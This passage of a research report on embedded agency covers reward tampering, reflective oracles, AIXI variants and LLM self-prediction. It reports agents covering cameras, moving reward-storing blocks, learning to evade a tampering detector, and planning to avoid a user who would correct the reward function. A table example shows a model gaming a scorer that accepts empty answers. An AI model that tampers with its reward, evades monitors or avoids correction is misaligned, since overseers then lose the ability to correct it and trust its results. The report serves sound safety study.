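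Engineers have to write the scoring rule before the agent has learned its model, which makes the rule difficult to specify. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name and photograph, and having it look for matching structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails. He supports this with two simple examples, not a general proof. The robot arm avoids the matching problem because its engineers chose the gripper's position as a variable themselves.

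### Planning with the current reward function

The arm could also rewrite the image program so that it always returns 10. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates this from covering the camera, because changing the reward function and changing its input require different remedies.

For the reward function, they analyze a solution that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and let $k$ be the present. The two objectives are

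$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

A standard agent that considers rewriting the program counts all the 10s it would receive. An agent that uses the current function scores the results with today's program instead. If the gripper is off the target and the lens is clear, that score is 0.

The agent's reward function may still change later, for example because a person corrects it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the initial function gives 1 point for each rock and takes away 1 for each diamond. A user on the agent's route will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly. With one diamond and two rocks, the outcomes are:

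| Agent | What it does | Reward it observes per step at the end | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that plans for changes avoids the user because a corrected function would make it gather diamonds, which scores as a loss under its current function. The agent that ignores changes plans as if it will always use its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Once the user corrects the function, this agent plans with the new one. Similarly, Q-learning ignored interruptions in the off-switch game.

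Everitt and colleagues prove their results under three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption.
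- The reward depends only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function will be in the future.

It is hard to guarantee that the reward process in a physical machine is private. If a complicated reward formula takes longer to compute, it also heats the processor, and a robot that models this has a reason to switch to a simpler formula. Assuming that the reward process is private therefore keeps part of the Cartesian boundary in place.

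Current-function planning also doesn't stop the robot from using the cloth, because the current program gives a black image a 10. To address this kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly even after the model changes. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence that the gripper is on the target as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward missing the target. Robots that retrain their self-models after damage could have this problem if their reward used the network's internal numbers instead of a named quantity such as position.

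### Reward stored in movable blocks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested making delusion boxes a natural part of simulated worlds, for example by letting agents bend the light around them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described a simulated three-dimensional world with no separate reward channel. The software stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from there. The agent can also pick up the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

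Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored and observed values ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
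|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, true reward supplied directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went to the blocks and carried them around instead of collecting apples. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

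The detector was a neural network that recognized tampering, subtracted points for it and ended the episode if its confidence was high enough. When tested on a separately trained agent, it ended 98 percent of episodes. But an agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46 percent of its episodes, this agent tampered without triggering the detector. This result fits Soares's warning about punishing attempts to control the reward.

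In approval training, a supervisor rates how good an action is, including its long-term effects, and the agent tries to get the best rating for its next action only. Such an agent has no reason to look for the blocks, but it still moved them when it came across them while collecting apples.

Decoupled approval goes further by having the agent choose two actions independently, carry out one, and ask the supervisor about the other. Suppose the arm's supervisor rates touching the target 1 and covering the camera 0, but covering the camera adds 10 to the next rating the arm receives. With ordinary approval, touching receives 1 and covering receives 10. With decoupled approval, if the arm covers the camera a fifth of the time, the ratings for both actions rise by 2 on average. Touching then averages 3 and covering averages 2, so training favors touching.

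Uesato and colleagues proved that the average policy-gradient update is the same as it would be without tampering, provided that tampering shifts all ratings equally. If the arm could persuade its supervisor that covering cameras is good, only that rating would rise and the guarantee would not hold. The ratings in the experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so they were better than most human supervisors could give. The researchers trained two copies of most agents, and results for the standard agent differed by about 20 percentage points between copies.

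### Do trained agents want reward at all?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will probably not pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would rather go hungry and get the reward than eat the pizza and get no reward.

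Turner sees reward as something that changes the agent during training. When an action leads to a high reward, the training program strengthens whatever produced that action. If the arm only ever touches the target, training strengthens target-touching and need not create a desire for high readings. Çağatan and Zhao's boat-race models, which never tried a full lap, fit this account.

In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. It therefore doesn't cover mechanism planners that seek the highest predicted reading, since reward is their target by design. Other critics say that the argument conflates what the training algorithm optimizes with what the trained agent pursues. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* adds that the two processes are separate only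 once training stops, because an agent that keeps learning while it acts is still being changed by reward. Critics also disagree with Turner about whether his argument applies to language models that reason about their own scoring.

REALab doesn't settle the dispute. The standard agent preferred a high reading to apples, as a reward optimizer would. But training had reinforced block-carrying thousands of times, so the agent might have learned only to carry blocks. One test would be to store the reward in something else after training, such as the angle of a lever, and let the agent see that the blocks no longer affect it. An agent that had learned only to carry blocks would probably keep carrying them, while one that pursued reward would go to the lever.

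### When to leave reward out

Leaving the reward process out of the model is sensible for most present-day robots. Kumar and colleagues note that the machines that calculate rewards are often outside the robot's working area, so the robot can't reach them. If the planner's formula also uses positions instead of readings, the robot gains nothing by covering a camera.

The same design can also hide faults. If someone bumps the camera so that every measured position is off by 3 centimeters, the formula planner stops 3 centimeters from the target and still gives itself a score of 1. A mechanism planner could compare the camera with the joint sensors, detect that the camera has moved and correct for it. But it could also predict the effect of putting a cloth over the lens, so the planner is safe only if it scores its plans by the gripper's actual position.

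A formula planner can also overestimate how well its plan will work without tampering with any reward machinery. When it searches thousands of plans for the highest predicted score, it tends to pick plans that its model scores too highly. Chen and Tan's arm, for instance, missed its targets by far more than its self-model predicted.

Leaving reward out of the model doesn't keep it out of training either. The REALab agents received no model of how the blocks stored reward, but the standard agent still learned to move the blocks. Kumar and colleagues point out that training on data collected in advance limits the opportunities for tampering, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it. If the engineers retrain the arm every night on the day's readings, a cloth that falls over the lens one afternoon will add a run of 10s to the data, and the arm may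 reach for the cloth the next morning.

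## Can any formal theory place the reasoner inside its own world-model?

A robot arm can model its camera, its image program and the memory that stores its reward. But engineers can keep adding parts to this model without ever including the computation that runs it. Several theorists have tried to solve this problem by defining a reasoner whose hypotheses include, from the start, worlds that contain the reasoner.

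### Three open questions

Solomonoff's prediction problem is exact because it fixes which worlds count (all computer programs), how to weight them (by simplicity) and how to score a predictor. The score adds up the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each bit $x_t$ that arrived:

$$S = \sum_t \log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

A predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 scores −100 after 100 bits. A perfect predictor scores 0.

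Soares considers all three choices unsettled for a reasoner inside the world. Almost no programs contain a copy of any given reasoner, so it would be strange to test the reasoner on all of them. Testing it only on programs that do contain it requires a definition of "contain," and he reports that intuitions about this have been hard to make precise. The set of worlds must also include the real one. Scientists once took reality to be Newtonian, so a definition that builds in today's physics may exclude the real world.

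An embedded reasoner is hard to score because it can change what it has to predict. Suppose the walking robot is scored on how well it predicts black and white pixels from its camera. If it drapes a cloth over the lens and gives "black" a probability of 0.99 each time, it scores about −1.4 on the next 100 pixels, which is nearly perfect. If it instead adds a second camera, it learns more about the world but can get twice as many pixels wrong. Soares asks whether a reasoner should get credit for building sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict, and Solomonoff's score provides no way to decide.

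The prior should favor simple worlds, but simplicity depends on the language that describes them. Changing the language changes the error bounds for pure prediction only by a constant, but it can matter much more for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of universal computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

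For example, an agent might earn a reward of 0.1 per step from a routine when it could earn 0.5 by leaving. If its prior gives a 90 percent chance that leaving means zero reward forever, the expected value of leaving is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ per step, so the agent stays and never learns that leaving was safe. The prior is therefore a problem even for agents that are not part of the world they model.

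### A reasoner too large for its own hypotheses

Soares's scaled-down inductor gave zero probability to any world that contained it, because such a world would take more steps to simulate than the inductor allowed. If it runs a million programs, each of which models a possible world, for up to a million steps each, it needs up to a trillion steps per turn, but no world it models can use more than a million.

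Raising the limit doesn't help, because an inductor that allows a trillion steps per program needs a million trillion steps itself. Testing fewer programs doesn't help either. Even an inductor that ran a single program for a million steps would need a few more to compare the output with its data, and those extra steps would put its own world past the limit.

The contradiction arises only if the reasoner computes each candidate world in full. The walking robot's one-line equation for its chip temperature covers part of the robot's own hardware with almost no computation, because it doesn't simulate the chip. Soares makes the same point more generally when he says that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it can't compute. To do this, the agent needs sensible probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't finished, and in 2015 Soares knew of no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

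### Describing yourself and predicting yourself

A program can contain a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that any program can have a version that obtains its own complete code and uses it as data. For example, the walking robot's controller could compute a checksum of its own code and compare it with the value its engineers recorded, which would reveal many memory faults.

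Predicting what the code will do is harder. Suppose a forecaster could take any program and always report correctly, in finite time, whether it will output 0 or 1. We could then write a program that obtains its own code, runs the forecaster on it and outputs the opposite of the forecast. The forecast for that program would be wrong, so no such forecaster can exist.

The argument applies only to forecasts that the program can read before it acts. An observer who keeps the forecast secret can still predict the contrary program. The argument also does not prevent a robot from predicting an ordinary steering program that has no rule for defying forecasts. But Solomonoff induction considers every program, so an ideal reasoner that uses it cannot exclude the contrary ones.

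Giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no forecasts is not enough by itself. Suppose the contrary program outputs 0 when the forecast probability of a 1 is above one half, and outputs 1 otherwise. A forecast of 0.7 then guarantees a 0, while a forecast of 0.3 or 0.5 guarantees a 1. No forecast is right, because the program's behavior jumps at one half. If the program responded gradually, outputting 1 with probability $1 - p$ when the forecast was $p$, a forecast of one half would be right.

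### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that a program can consult and that may answer questions no program could settle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that themselves consult it. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), it avoids the contradictions this self-reference could cause by answering some questions at random.

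Each question to the oracle is whether a program $M$, given an input $h$, outputs 1 with probability greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle on whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 exceeds one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If the chance were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. Only a chance of exactly one half is consistent, so the oracle must answer with a fair coin flip. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can give consistent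 answers for all programs at once.

When a program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the program's chance of outputting 1 as any number $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5. A program can find $q$ by asking the oracle questions that each halve the range of possible values, and ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth.

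### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, let AIXI's hypotheses use such an oracle. The agent uses the oracle too, so it is no more powerful than the worlds it considers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) builds the prior in the usual way, giving a program $T$ a weight of $2^{-K(T)}$, where $K(T)$ is the length of its shortest description. A program with the oracle can compute the resulting mixture, which gives every world in the class a fixed share of its weight. A world that contains the agent is therefore among the agent's hypotheses, so the learning problem is realizable.

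The title comes from a problem the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player chooses the best response to a range of strategies the other might use. The players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other player will actually do. Adding each player's best response to the strategies the other considers does not ensure this. Once Ben considers Anna's best response, his own may change. Anna must then consider Ben's new strategy, which may change hers, and so on.

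The oracle provides a complete set of strategies. In matching pennies, for example, Anna wins if two coins show the same face, and Ben wins if they differ, so any firm prediction of their choices gives one of them a reason to switch. The only consistent forecast is that each player chooses heads with probability one half, and the oracle's random answers supply the randomness. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

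Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They note that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide the missing proof. They also show that players who know neither the game nor each other's strategies approach an equilibrium if each one occasionally picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

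Reflective AIXI has an unexpected advantage in computability. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its estimate until it settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, though a version that comes within a small margin of the best score is. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, since it suggests a way to approximate AIXI, but they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power.

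Soares asks which worlds count, and in reflective AIXI they are all the worlds that an oracle program can produce. Reflective AIXI keeps the simplicity prior and still uses reward as the score. Its worlds can contain other agents of the same kind, including agents that learn. It could also model a hot processor as an object, as the walking robot could if it had a thermometer. But the original version still receives its reward through an input channel and plans as though it will control every later action. So it can model another agent whose chip is failing, yet it plans its next hundred steps as if its own chip were sound. The oracle isn't a physical object in the model, so it can't overheat or break.

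### Treating actions as data

A more direct idea is to give the agent's actions the same status as everything else it observes. AIXI predicts its inputs and takes its actions as given. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and inputs,

$$a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 a_3 e_3 \ldots$$

where $a_t$ is an action and $e_t$ is the observation and reward that follow it. The agent then chooses actions using predictions from this history. Wyeth and Hutter remark that many people had assumed this would fail, apparently without anyone analyzing it in detail.

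One consequence is that the agent's own choices become evidence. Suppose it considers two equally likely hypotheses about its chip. A sound chip would make it turn left 90 percent of the time, and a faulty chip 30 percent of the time. When the agent turns left, the probability of a sound chip rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Ordinary AIXI would stay at 0.5, but joint AIXI can learn about its substrate from its own behavior, which no robot self-model in this comparison can do. However, if the agent prefers worlds where its chip is sound, it has a reason to turn left because doing so is evidence that the chip is sound, even though turning left repairs nothing.

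Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its reward is the same number. Using a 2011 result on sequence prediction, they proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never comes to reliably predict that the reward will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks toward zero. AIXI does not have this problem. If the shortest program for this environment is 10 bits long, AIXI assigns the correct series a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, however long the series gets.

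They fix this by normalizing the predictions, dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum so that no probability is left for programs that stop producing output. Suppose the action was 1, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 1, 0.001 to a 0 and 0.399 to no further output. After normalization, the probability of a 1 is $0.6/0.601$, or about 99.8 percent. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with chance events remains open.

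Together, the two results show that the remaining doubt in the troublesome sequences comes from the probability that there will be no next reward. It can't come from the wrong reward, whose probability must become negligible compared with that of the right one, since normalization would otherwise fail. Bensinger's discussion of the anvil problem included a proposal to treat the probability of no next reward as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Normalizing sets that estimate to zero, so it improves learning by removing the only part of the prediction that could represent the agent's own death.

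An agent that selects its own actions might never trigger this failure. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the harmful sequences are ones that no program can produce. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so they have no guarantee about what those choices look like. They do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice, and nobody can run it to find out.

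### Agents that predict their own next move

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023, an agent that keeps one set of beliefs about the environment and another about its own policy. It plans one step ahead and predicts what it will do afterward, instead of assuming that it will do whatever is best.

The Sarsa program that learned to avoid whisky in the gridworld tests was similar, since it valued each state by how it actually behaved there. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) combines one-step planning, a reflective oracle and a single set of beliefs about actions and inputs into what he calls self-reflective AIXI. It can represent the possibility that something will interfere with its actions.

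One of Wyeth's examples is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, but radiation scrambles the robot's moves 70 percent of the time, which costs 20. A planner that assumes control values the visit at 10. Self-reflective AIXI can learn to value it at

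$$0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 20 = -11$$

and stay out. If radiation damages its memory instead, it can still learn that it acts badly afterward. It needs no account of which beliefs the damage changed.

Wyeth prefers the radiation example to Soares's Heating Up game. He argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computing would learn how computing relates to heat, and that the game is an unfair test of one without that control. The program that chose how long to plan in timed games supports his first claim. In the radiation example, by contrast, more experience of the physical world doesn't help AIXI, because it plans its future actions and never predicts them.

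But an agent that doubts itself can be too cautious. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a second island and swims very well, though once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 40 percent chance of choosing to swim, jumping in has an expected value of only 0.4, so it stays on the beach and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that assumed it controlled its later choices would jump in, but it would also walk into the radiation in the earlier example.

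Catt and colleagues avoided this problem with a technical assumption, which they conjectured would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, with some exotic exceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never settles on the best response. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would do nearly as well as AIXI, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

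He also asks what happens when such an agent reads its own source code, a question about bridge hypotheses that nobody has answered. The agent would presumably become almost certain of its next decision. To judge the alternatives, it would then have to imagine actions that it believes it almost certainly won't take. The prior never gives these actions a probability of exactly zero, so the calculation is still defined, but the results might not be sensible.

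### Worlds that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further than Self-AIXI by combining the agent and its environment in a single program, called a universe, which produces both the agent's actions and its inputs. The agent has beliefs about which universe it is in.

To make this consistent, Meulemans and colleagues define a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictor, $\rho$. This predictor is a weighted average over all programs that can consult the oracle. Given a history $h$, a possible next bit $b$ and a probability $p$, the oracle answers whether $\rho(b \mid h) > p$. So $\rho$ predicts worlds in which agents use $\rho$. The proof that such an oracle exists is one of the paper's main results.

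Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle doesn't assign missing probability to 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues suggest giving that probability to a special symbol, which means that the universe and the agent have ceased to exist. This provides what normalized joint AIXI lacks. But all agents that use the new oracle must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles have neither restriction, and the paper also shows how to build embedded agents with them.

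When one program describes both the agent and its surroundings, the agent can also learn about itself from other agents. A world with two unrelated controllers of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but a world that runs one controller twice might take only 1,020. The simplicity prior then favors the second world by a factor of $2^{980}$, so the agent starts out inclined to expect similar agents to behave alike. The paper uses this to explain how copies of an agent might cooperate. The same reasoning might help with the anvil problem, since an agent whose hypotheses include copies of itself could learn about its own mortality from theirs, as people do from other people's deaths.

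The agent can also become more easily persuaded by imaginary dangers. If it believes that only agents in miserable universes ever leave their routine, it will treat leaving as evidence that its own universe is miserable. It therefore never leaves, so it never corrects the belief.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest toward placing the agent inside the world in 2012. In their most extreme model of space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world can read, alter or erase those bits like any others, so the model has no Cartesian boundary. The designers must choose the initial bits that will lead to the best future. To compare candidates, they need a probability for each way the world might treat those bits. Soares objects that the designers must supply these probabilities themselves, so the theory leaves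 out how a reasoner should form beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter think the theory captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Axioms for the machine's own hardware

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is unusual here because it starts with an ordinary computer. Its designers write axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the rewards. The hardware axioms state how the memory and processor change from one clock tick to the next. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that some rewrite of the code would earn more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine carries out that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

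In theory, this covers the substrate, the learner, the controller and the reward process. The axioms can even include heat. Suppose each step of the search adds 0.01 units of heat and the prizes in the Heating Up game self-destruct above 10 units. The machine could prove that it should stop searching and take the single prize. But searching for that proof also produces heat, so if the proof takes 1,200 steps to find, the prizes will be gone after 1,000, before the machine can use it.

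The machine also takes its axioms as given. If the real processor slows down in the afternoon sun and the axioms don't include this, the machine will reach wrong conclusions through valid proofs. A naturalized reasoner would have to learn the axioms and revise them when the hardware changed, and the theory doesn't explain how.

A further obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This makes it hard for the machine to justify a new version of itself that makes decisions by the same type of proof.

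No one appears to have run a full Gödel machine. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues borrowed the name for a system that has run, the Darwin Gödel Machine. A language model proposes changes to a programming agent's code, and the system keeps versions that do well on programming tests. It tests changes instead of proving that they help, and it has no axioms about its hardware.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

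Vanessa Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that produce the reasoner's inputs, whereas Kosoy's are joint claims about the outputs of computer programs and the physical state of the world. For example, one such claim might be that the left motor turns if a certain program outputs 1.

The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. Suppose the walking robot can choose between a shady route worth a guaranteed 7 and a sunny route worth 10, or nothing if its chip overheats. The robot knows only that the chance of overheating on the sunny route is between 0.1 and 0.4. An agent that settled on the midpoint, 0.25, would value the sunny route at 7.5 and take it. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the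 worst case, 0.4, so it values the sunny route at 6 and takes the shady one.

This helps with the inductor that was too large for its own hypotheses, because a hypothesis no longer has to compute the whole world. It can make a claim about the chip, leave everything else open and still be true.

The "physicalism" part is how the agent locates itself in its world-model. Kosoy defines an operation, the bridge transform, that determines which programs a physical world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from the program would have changed the world's physical state. For example, the left motor might turn only if program $G$ outputs 1 in one world, but turn regardless of $G$'s output in another. If $G$ in fact outputs 1, the two worlds look the same, but only the first runs $G$.

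Formally, let $\Gamma$ be the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs, and $\Phi$ the set of physical states. The transform turns a hypothesis about pairs $(y, x)$ into one about triples:

$$(y,\ x) \in \Gamma \times \Phi \quad\longrightarrow\quad (y,\ \alpha,\ x), \qquad y \in \alpha \subseteq \Gamma$$

Here $y$ is the correct assignment of outputs, $x$ is the physical state, and $\alpha$ contains every assignment that the physical world does not rule out. In the first world, the turning motor rules out assignments in which $G$ outputs 0, but in the second it rules out none.

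An agent that knows its own source code can then ask which inputs the world runs that code on, and those inputs are its observations. Cai and the machine with a microscope needed a separate bridge hypothesis to link physics to data, but here the link follows from the hypothesis about physics. Different hypotheses can also use different kinds of physical states, so the theory doesn't assume current physics. In a world where the anvil lands, the agent's code receives no later inputs, and the agent can describe that world as easily as any other.

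The theory also answers Soares's question about scoring in an unusual way. The agent's goals depend on which programs the world runs and what they output, not on a reward signal. The agent gains nothing by covering a camera unless doing so changes the computations it cares about. But the mathematics requires that running one more program never makes a world worse. Such an agent could not object to a simulation of someone suffering, for example, though most people would want it to.

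Kosoy's agent models more of itself than any AIXI variant does, but the theory is a set of definitions and theorems, not a program. The bridge transform ranges over every assignment of outputs to programs. Just 20 programs that each output 0 or 1 have $2^{20}$ possible assignments, about a million, and the transform works with sets of them. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesian methods more promising the more he studies them, but he worries that a theory built by inventing algorithms with provable guarantees may not describe what a much more capable designer would build.

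### How far the proposals reach

The table applies the report's checklist to each proposal. None of the proposals has been run as defined, although programs that approximate ordinary AIXI have been. Joel Veness and colleagues published one in 2011 that learned to play several small games.

| Proposal | Substrate | Learner and controller | Reward process | Computing power assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
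| Reflective AIXI | As an object in the world | Models those of other agents; assumes control of its own actions | Reward is an input | Unlimited, with an oracle |
| Joint AIXI | Only through effects on its actions and inputs | Treats its past actions as evidence | Reward is an input | Unlimited |
| Self-AIXI | Outside | Predicts its own policy, separately from the world | Reward is an input | Unlimited |
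| Self-reflective AIXI | Through effects on its future actions | Predicts its own actions | Reward is an input | Unlimited, with an oracle |
| Embedded universal agents, Meulemans and colleagues | Through effects on its actions and inputs | Part of each possible universe | Reward is an input | Unlimited, with a shared oracle |
| Space-time embedded agents | Inside the world | Inside the world | Designers judge the future of the world | Unlimited for the designers |
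| Gödel machine | Axioms | Axioms | Axioms | An ordinary computer, with no bound on search time |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Inside the physical hypothesis | The agent's code, wherever the world runs it | Goals concern computations, not reward | Unlimited |

*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), a review of possible routes to superintelligence, calls the AIXI framework the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It credits Meulemans and colleagues with letting an AIXI-style agent consider itself and others like it as part of the environment. The credit is fair if it refers only to which worlds the agent can consider.

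Meulemans and colleagues are more cautious about the rest. Their agents are incomputable, and any practical version will probably lose the guarantee that the true world is among its hypotheses. They don't know whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse. All their agents must consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent before any agent acts. They also leave open how an agent can safely rewrite its own decision procedure.

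Wyeth defends setting computing limits aside. An optimal theory for limited machines would amount to the best possible program for every computer, which he considers far too much to demand. He prefers to ask how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, since problems such as radiation damage don't seem to depend on computing limits. He admits this could produce a "theory of nothing," because any agent inside a limited universe is itself limited.

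Most of the walking robot's problem comes from limits on time and heat. Reflective AIXI plans without taking time or producing heat, so its theory doesn't address when the robot should stop planning.

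## Do large language models represent their own hardware, training and reward?

The walking robot has to measure its own processor to find out that heat slows it down. A large language model can learn from text that heat slows processors. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes chip manuals, machine learning papers and many descriptions of earlier language models. So it can describe how systems like itself work without observing itself.

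A large language model's statements about itself are hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard network design). If its developers trained it to give that answer, the answer is not evidence that the model can examine its own structure. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that knows its own name, which it probably learned from later training or from instructions in the prompt.

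A model might know about AI systems in general, have access to its own states, or use either kind of information to choose its actions. Examples for the substrate, the learning process and the reward process might look like this:

| | General knowledge | Access to its own case | Use in choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Chips slow down when they overheat | Its own chip is overheating now | It writes shorter answers to cool the chip |
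| Learning | Further training can change a model's habits | Training has made it write insecure code | It checks its code more carefully |
| Reward | Scoring programs can have bugs | The program scoring it accepts empty answers | It submits an empty answer |

Current models have a great deal of the knowledge in the first column. Most of the experiments concern the second.

### Predicting its own answers

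*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. You feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a medical measurement. A language model would have privileged access if it could report something about itself that another model with the same evidence could not work out.

Binder and colleagues tested this by having one model predict its own answers and a second model predict those same answers. A typical question gave the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount," and asked for the second letter of the first model's continuation. If the first model would have continued with "Fuji," the right answer was "u." The predicting model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

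At first, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them, or trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent at predicting its own behavior, and Llama scored 36.6 percent at predicting GPT-4o's.

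Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, the researchers also changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model. The fine-tuning data included no questions asking GPT-4o to predict what it would do. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorized about itself.

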